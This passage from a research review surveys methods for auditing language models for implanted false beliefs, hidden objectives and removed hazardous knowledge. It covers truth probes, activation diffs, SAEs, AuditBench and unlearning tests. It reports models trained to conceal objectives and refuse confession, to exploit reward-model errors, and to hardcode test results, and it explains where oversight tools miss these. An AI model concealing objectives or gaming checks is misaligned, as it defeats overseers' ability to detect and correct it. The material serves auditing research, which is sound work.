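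For each missed claim, a probe trained at one layer on the other 59 subjects did not find a direction that also worked for that claim. This result is slightly narrower than Slocum and colleagues' description of the missed claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. Another layer or a nonlinear classifier might do better. But an auditor would usually do worse than this probe, because its designers could train it on 19 other labelled falsehoods from the same model.

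#### A second internal method with the same blind spot

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different tool, a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words the model is disposed to output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared while Qwen3-8B processed a false claim. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim.

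They then tested models that had each come to accept one false claim through SDF. The tool still showed words related to falsity for other false claims, but not for that one, so the training had not broken the tool.

The paper's main experiment trained a single model on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. The model tended to act on any new claim placed in the same part of the prompt. The lens again showed almost no sign of falsity, although the model abandoned the claim more readily than the SDF models did when a user pushed back. As with the standard truth probe, a claim that the model had only read in its prompt could look true internally without being a firm belief.

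#### Comparing the probe with an outside record

These tools measure what the model treats as true, so a falsehood it accepts can go undetected unless auditors check against an outside record. With a truth probe, they could use a drug label as that record. They could run "the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram" and "the dose is 150 milligrams per kilogram" through the model, and record a hit if the probe gives a higher truth score to the version that the label contradicts. Most of the implanted claims in the standard experiment would have produced such a hit. The probe adds to ordinary questioning mainly when a model might state one dose while representing another as correct.

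### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Auditors without an outside record for every subject can look for what has changed since an earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same text to a model before and after finetuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

*difference = activation after training − activation before training*

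They took this difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the finetuning. To interpret the result, they translated it into words, which included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a small Gemma model that had learned the false baking claims. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something like a scientific manual for baking cakes.

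To measure how useful these traces are, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been finetuned on. The test covered 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. The others had learned things such as risky financial advice or a fondness for cats. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For an SDF model, a grade of 2 required only the general topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific false claims, such as the oven temperature.

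| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is therefore very good at showing auditors where to look but less good at identifying what is wrong there. An agent that discovers a model was recently trained on text about cakes still needs a reliable recipe to find out that the baking temperature in that text is false.

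With two of the model types, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the finetuned model with the version from before chat training instead of with its immediate predecessor. The narrow training came last in these tests, and its trace was still readable among the changes from chat training.

#### How ordinary text hides the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the trace with its value from the earlier model. Predictions of the finetuning documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

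If overfitting is the cause, more varied training text should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also lost much of the false belief, but two other small models kept more of theirs. Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mixture as standard in their 70-billion-parameter model, where most of the beliefs were strong. Adding ordinary text could therefore hide a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it to. In a separate test, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad finetuning that turns a model into a chat assistant.

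#### Errors with no clean predecessor

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this kind of search to the way programmers review only the lines of code that an update has changed. It recommends comparing a model before and after finetuning when people already trust the earlier version. That trust is misplaced if the model learned a wrong dose in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Both versions then store the dose, so it doesn't show up as a difference between them.

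A developer could instead compare pretraining checkpoints from before and after the model read the bad page, but these would also differ because of everything else the model read in between. If each of the hundred copies of the page in the earlier trillion-token example is 1,000 tokens long, they make up one ten-millionth of the text, whereas the agents had already failed when synthetic documents made up half. Those experiments used much smaller models and a different stage of training, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large makes a readable trace very unlikely.

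Auditors can also compare the model with one from another developer. Anthropic describes a tool that learns features for two models together and reserves part of its dictionary for features that only one of them has. When the tool compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it found a Qwen feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. It found the feature again in all five runs. Suppressing the feature led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

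This kind of comparison doesn't need a clean predecessor but, like the reference atlases, it can miss an error that both models learned from the same web page. To detect a false claim as specific as one dose, the tool must also learn a feature for it, but the examples Anthropic reports are broad patterns of behaviour. A single comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model, and perhaps only a small fraction of them matter for safety.

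### Why implanted beliefs are easier to find than natural ones

Slocum and colleagues exposed many of their implants much more simply, by asking the models whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs. The models often named the false claim.

The synthetic documents probably explain this. The claims were odd given what the language model that wrote the documents had learned, and it often presented them as unexpected discoveries. Words that express surprise were much more common in these documents than in ordinary web text, so the models trained on them seem to have learned the claims together with the idea that they are surprising. A web page with a misprinted dose presents it as routine, so a model that learned the dose from that page would probably not mention it when asked about surprising beliefs.

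The same quirk may have helped the stricter truth probe. The researchers used an SAE to see which features the probe relied on. Some were active on false statements, while others concerned hypothetical situations or whether something is normal and conventional. The probe may therefore have detected some falsehoods because the documents made them sound surprising, in which case its 60% sensitivity would overstate how well it detects natural errors. When the researchers left out the true implants, so that the probe could also use general signs of synthetic text, it detected the plausible claims from before the cutoff more easily but still missed every claim from after it.

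SDF has other detectable effects. Models trained without the tag and the added web pages brought up the implanted claim where it wasn't relevant. One model, which had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. When the researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, some named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when told that the new information was true. The models were reporting a subject that training had made prominent, which doesn't show that they recognised the claim as false.

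Sutradhar and Roger also found that, as a side effect, the models that had each learned one claim were worse than the original model at saying whether things were real or fictional. An auditor might notice this confusion without finding the false claim behind it. A few wrong doses in a trillion tokens of training text would hardly cause this confusion.

These marks matter whenever auditors use SDF to plant positives. If a tool finds 90% of the planted false doses, some of the hits may come from the tone of the documents or the prominence of the subject, and its hit rate for natural errors could be much lower. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to make sure the documents don't describe the claim as surprising, and to check for simple tricks like their own question. Auditors can also plant true doses through the same kind of documents. If a tool flags the true doses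 as often as the false ones, it is detecting the finetuning, and its hit rate doesn't show whether it would find a wrong dose that the model learned from a web page.

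## Audits of models with planted behaviours: how often they succeed

Auditors cannot measure a tool's sensitivity on the model they are auditing, because nobody knows how many targets the tool examined but failed to detect. If researchers plant the targets themselves, they know the total and can count the misses.

The result is still only an estimate. Suppose auditors plant a wrong dose in each of ten copies of a model, and their tool finds all ten. A tool with sensitivity *s* would do this with probability *s*^10, so the lowest sensitivity compatible with ten hits, at 95% confidence, is

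*s = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 74%*

To show that the sensitivity is at least 95%, the auditors need 59 hits out of 59, or 92 out of 93. If they initially put the chance that the model stores a wrong dose at 10%, and their search covers that dose, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.8% if the sensitivity is 74% and to 0.6% if it is 95%.

These figures assume that the planted behaviours are independent of each other and as hard to find as naturally occurring ones. Neither assumption can be relied on in the tests published so far.

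### Fifty-two false claims about reward models

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers to imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They used synthetic documents to teach Claude that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five.

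The model also exploited errors it was not directly trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had none. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with data succeeded and the fourth failed.

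Three successes out of four are compatible with a success rate as low as 25%. The teams with data succeeded three times out of three, which is compatible with a rate as low as 37%. All the teams audited the same model, so the exercise can't show how success varies between hidden objectives. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

The contribution of SAEs was mixed. One researcher on the best-performing team succeeded in only 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that this activated until one led to the documents about reward models. But given the same sentence, a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found those documents equally well.

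The SAE did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Semantic search returned other recipes, while the SAE showed features for reward-model errors alongside features for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model error features on and off and confirmed that those features caused the model to add the chocolate.

The exercise is unusually close to an audit for stored claims, because the 52 errors were false claims and the teams had to list them. But the teams' main breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that stated the claims outright, after which they could read the list or ask the model for it. If a model had learned a wrong dose from one bad web page, auditors would have no such set of documents to find.

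### Translating activations into text

The fourth team's failure left open whether auditors could succeed without training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested this on a variant of the same model.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor predicts the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE.

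A description that leaves out something important makes the vector harder to rebuild, so training pushes the verbalizer to include it. The researchers first trained both networks on text summaries written by Claude so that the descriptions would start out readable. After this step, the NLA explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded descriptions that improved reconstruction, raised this to between 60% and 80%.

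This procedure does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Descriptions of general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor could therefore put some trust in a mention of children's painkillers, but much less in a specific dose such as 150 milligrams per kilogram.

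The researchers built an auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it different combinations of tools. They trained the NLA on general text without the synthetic documents, but its networks started as copies of the audited model and so retained some implicit information about those documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

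SAEs trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias. In earlier research on this model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the synthetic documents and failed with one trained on text without them. As with the London boroughs, the dictionary's coverage limited what a search could find.

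NLAs helped agents see what the habits had in common, but did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found, even though each habit corresponded to one of the false claims about reward models. They would therefore help an auditor looking for a hidden objective more than one who needs a list of false claims.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Auditors who don't know what they are looking for can't choose a layer this way, and repeating the audit on one model doesn't measure how often they would choose a suitable layer in other models.

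### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of planted behaviours in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours using either synthetic documents that described it or chat transcripts that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder one showed them only good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

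The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every test and had one additional tool in most. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

Some tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the beginning of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model wrote a message as if it were the user, and with text completion it continued plain text outside the chat format. The "scaffolded" versions of these tools used another language model to generate up to 100 varied prompts at once.

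| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across the 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. The five that did were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates activations into likely next words) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models made with synthetic documents and the milder concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

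The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were made with synthetic documents and the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were made with transcripts and KTO. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. If these rates applied to the painkiller audit, a clean result would lower the chance of a wrong dose from 10% to 5.1% at the easiest group's rate, or to 8.0% at the hardest group's.

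#### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for this gap.

Agents often left available tools unused. They never called ordinary text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which is why having another model generate the prompts helped so much. Steering models towards honesty distracted agents, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and agents wasted effort investigating these. Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. When they audited a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

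Better use of the same evidence can make an audit much more likely to succeed. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With SAEs, it succeeded in eight, after features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

Auditors have to test the whole procedure, including the person or agent who interprets the output. If a tool shows a relevant feature for 90% of planted claims and the auditor recognises half of those features, the audit catches 45% of the claims.

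#### Why 56 models are not 56 trials

Four models share each behaviour, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Using only ordinary chat, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17. Audits of models with the same behaviour are therefore likely to succeed or fail together.

If an audit found the hidden behaviour in all 56 models and the results were independent, its sensitivity would be at least 95%. If the four models with each behaviour always gave the same result, there would be only 14 independent trials, and the lower bound would fall to 81%. The correct bound lies between these two, depending on how strongly the results are correlated. The 16 runs per model show how consistently an agent finds a particular planted behaviour, but they don't add new planted behaviours to the sample.

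Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always submit ten guesses. The success rates therefore measure how often an agent names the behaviour when it knows one is there. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report, and would miss some targets because the evidence was too weak. Pooling all 16 runs could catch behaviours that single runs miss, but it would also leave up to 160 guesses to check.

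### The same quirk, planted differently

Some AuditBench models could be easier to audit than others with the same behaviour because they showed it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three quirks: a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. To control for frequency, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

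Detection rates still differed widely. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. The rate was 16.3% in models distilled from these, meaning trained on their outputs. It was 10.8% in models that acquired the quirk from altered data in a normal stage of post-training, as might happen by accident.

In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing unrelated data into the training set substantially lowered the activation oracles' success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. These results complicate Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces of finetuning. A tester therefore can't assume that a mixed training set makes a planted behaviour harder to detect or more realistic.

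These models are very small and their quirks are harmless, so the percentages probably don't apply to a commercial model. The variation is more informative, because an auditor who validated a tool on only one kind of plant could have measured a sensitivity several times too high or too low for another. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks introduced even earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they did not test this. A wrong dose learned in pretraining would be one such quirk.

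### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that models had acquired naturally. Their procedure, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
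3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 answers that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's parameters caused the mistake, since only one answer in 30 was wrong after the agent renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

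The researchers used such experiments to test three tools: activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one tool. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

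The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edit with an effect receives a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the text alone, 0.810 with activation oracles, 0.808 with the NLA and 0.812 with the SAE. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

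The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. In an audit with these rates, a clean result would be less reassuring with the NLA, lowering a 10% prior probability of a problem to 4.8%, compared with 3.9% without it.

#### Why natural causes are harder to see

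Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word in the activations when nobody has mentioned it. The causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs almost always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. In a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included the connection for only three.

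An auditor looking for a wrong dose would have a similar problem, because neither the drug nor the idea of a dose would look out of place in the activations from a conversation about that drug.

In one case, an NLA did help with something like a stored false claim. Gemma's answer attributed an oddity in a piece of decompiled code to a trick for preventing compiler optimisation, when it was only a by-product of decompiling. The NLA's descriptions repeated the wrong explanation and never mentioned decompiling, which helped the predictor conclude that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code. But because the error was already in Gemma's answer, an auditor who knew about compilers could have caught it without the NLA.

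#### How far the null result reaches

CHIVE measures how well a tool helps explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so its scores are not detection rates for stored claims. The researchers also call it a proxy, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. All three tools read activations, and the missing connection might be visible only in the weights. Nobody knows how well any predictor could do without running the edits.

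In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Investigators also often use these tools before a release to study what a model believed, a different question from what caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them only as "suggestive evidence".

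*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also reports that activation oracles did worse than an outside model that only read the text. In five tests of detecting misconduct such as lying or cheating in a model's conversations, the oracles had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for the outside model. The model itself scored 0.907 after being trained to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate "observer" role. Two larger outside models with the same training data scored below 0.7, which suggests that the observer benefited from sharing the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit in their own training experiments, so the advantage may depend on the task. Like a truth probe, such an observer has no obvious way to recognise a wrong dose that the model believes is correct.

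### Measuring sensitivity for wrong doses

None of these rates can be used as the sensitivity of the painkiller audit. The planted-behaviour tests mostly concern habits and objectives, which an agent can often notice in conversation, and their success rates combine coverage with sensitivity. For example, an AuditBench agent that never poses as an Anthropic researcher may miss the behaviour of a model that flatters only those researchers. An audit with a list of drugs has a different coverage problem, which its auditors can partly measure from the list.

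The auditors would have to run their own test, planting wrong doses in copies of the model due for release. Slocum and colleagues spent $80 per claim on synthetic documents. At that rate, the documents for 59 doses would cost about $4,700, plus the cost of training and auditing the copies. Each dose should concern a different drug. Some copies should contain correct doses planted in the same way, or no planted dose, so the auditors can measure false alarms. Whoever searches the copies should not know what was planted in each.

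Even if auditors detected all 59 of 59 planted behaviours, this would not establish 95% sensitivity for every kind of planted behaviour. Plausible falsehoods were much harder for a truth probe to detect than implausible ones, so auditors would need about 59 planted falsehoods for each level of plausibility they want to make a separate claim about. They should also use several planting methods and report the detection rate for each.

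The rate would be lower for natural errors, but by an unknown amount. Suppose it fell by a factor of 2.5, as the activation oracles' success rate did between directly trained and distilled models. A sensitivity of 95% on planted doses would then become 38% on natural errors, and a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a wrong dose to 6.4%, instead of 0.6%. The distilled models also had planted quirks, so the rate may fall even further for a wrong dose that the model learned from a web page.

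## Hazardous knowledge that was removed or filtered out

Hazardous claims are usually true, so checking them against a drug label doesn't help. Developers instead try to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge. They either alter a finished model until it stops giving the knowledge out (unlearning) or delete documents on the subject before pretraining (filtering). In both cases, auditors may search the model's components and find no trace of the knowledge, but how much this result establishes depends heavily on which method the developer used.

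### Unlearning can blind a probe

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use widely. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions are proxies because they cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The test has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses it to score a newer unlearning method.

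Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to produce disturbed activations in some layers on prompts about the unwanted subject, and its usual activations on other prompts. The model then does badly on WMDP but keeps most of its accuracy elsewhere.

An auditor who probes a model treated with RMU will probably find no hazardous knowledge, because a probe reads activations and RMU has disturbed them on the prompts the auditor would use. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, even though people can still extract the knowledge with specially written prompts.

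Circuit breaking, another method, affects probes even more directly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) explains that it pushes the activations for harmful text to right angles with the original ones, which is meant to erase all linearly encoded information about that text. Linear probes detect this kind of information, so if a probe finds none, the auditor learns that the training met its target, but not what remains in the weights.

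Most unlearning research relies on the model's answers instead. *K-Bench* (2026) says that methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge is left. It adds that methods that intervene only while the model runs may suppress an answer and leave the underlying representation intact. Some questions can also be answered without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the accuracy a model loses through unlearning may therefore never have come from knowledge.

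### What light retraining brings back

Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for removal. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other answer been true. In symbols,

*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*

where *θ* is the original weights, *U(θ)* is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the right answer, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

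Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from each other, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the model answers the test questions correctly, the answers must have stayed in the weights, because the retraining data did not contain them.

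"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, a method that reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and included dates of historical events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, retraining on 628 of the questions brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

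That percentage includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 53%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. Measured above the level of guessing, the retrained model has recovered about 80% of the original's knowledge. In a control test on invented birthdays that the model had never seen, retraining raised accuracy to no more than 31.2%, so the procedure itself teaches very little about the held-out facts.

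Deeb and Roger also tried more aggressive unlearning on the historical dates. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%, but accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after retraining.

Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had taught the model by finetuning just beforehand. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A developer who demonstrates unlearning on such facts could therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

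A failed recovery does not prove removal either. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This is a useful positive control, though they say it is unclear how far the result applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

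### Edited-out facts that persist

A developer can also try to remove a single fact by editing the weights so that the model gives a different answer. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old answer survives. Without changing the edited weights, their tool, MEMENTO, learns one short prefix to place before the question that moves the model back towards its earlier answers. They fitted it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others.

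On average, MEMENTO recovered 80.07% of the held-out facts across three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B) and five editing methods. The researchers had not fitted the prefix to those facts, so it can't have contained the answers. The prefix normally consists of vectors that chat service users could not enter, but a version made of ordinary text still recovered 49.0%. AlphaEdit offered no special protection, with recovery rates between 80% and 85%, even though EditScope could almost never name its new objects from the weights.

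A fact counted as recovered if the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's, whether or not that prediction was correct. In a separate test, the unedited models recalled only about 36% of facts correctly without the prefix, so some of the recovered answers were probably wrong from the start. The result shows that earlier behaviour can return, but Baser and colleagues say it does not establish that the old knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

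Holmov and colleagues make the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. Their evidence comes from a mask for reversing edits, which removes at most about 15% of the weights in one edited layer. In the two models they analysed, the edit produced an amplified signal that attention heads in later layers picked up, while the later MLPs contributed much as before. The mask removed the extra attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, their success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They did not test other kinds of editing.

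An internal search of an edited model could easily miss the old fact. Baser and colleagues translated each layer's activations into words and found that, on an ordinary prompt, the original answer lost support in the later layers. With the prefix, its support grew much as it did in the unedited model. An auditor who didn't use the prefix and read only the later layers would have seen the new answer become dominant and might have concluded that the old one was gone.

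### Knowledge that does not appear in answers

Models can also store facts that they fail to give in their answers, even if nobody has tried to remove them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the difference in three open models with 8, 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then calculated

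*knowledge = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer*

They ranked the answers once by the model's own output, such as the probability it gave each answer, and once by a linear probe trained on its activations. The probe found more knowledge in every comparison, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 76%. It never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 attempts was correct.

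For these facts, searching the model's internals would have been much more informative than questioning it repeatedly. But the probe could only rank answers that someone had supplied, so to test for hazardous knowledge, auditors would need both the hazardous answer and convincing wrong ones.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger commercial models without access to their internals. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when shown the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that the tested models stored but could not recall directly.

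Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less reliably, often by a gap of more than 25 percentage points. All of these facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in their training data, so a step in an obscure laboratory protocol may be less well stored. Even so, a model's failure to answer an obscure question is weak evidence that it never learned the answer. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals would appear in its answers if the prompt gave the right context.

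### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from a collection of biology papers and flagged documents that contained at least two of those terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the text used in a final training stage. The weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

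The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions in which they could not compare the options, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering.

The difference became clear when the researchers finetuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A customer who finetunes a model on its own documents could accidentally undo circuit breaking in the same way. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

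Deeb and Roger's retraining data left out the facts they later tested, so a correct answer showed that the model had kept the knowledge. In this second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues retrained on papers about the tested subject, from which even a model with no knowledge of the subject could learn. Their result measures how much training the model needs to learn the subject, and they admit that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

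Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences held up when a model was both retrained and given the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document may not need much help from the model. That depends on how hard the document is to understand. These questions did not test that, because the abstract made each of them trivial.

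The researchers also tried adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, so that the model would learn false information in place of the missing knowledge. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and finetuning filtered models on such documents often raised their scores. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology enough to improve their guesses, and that facts altered one at a time did not fit together coherently. The synthetic documents about cakes, by contrast, all described one consistent false world.

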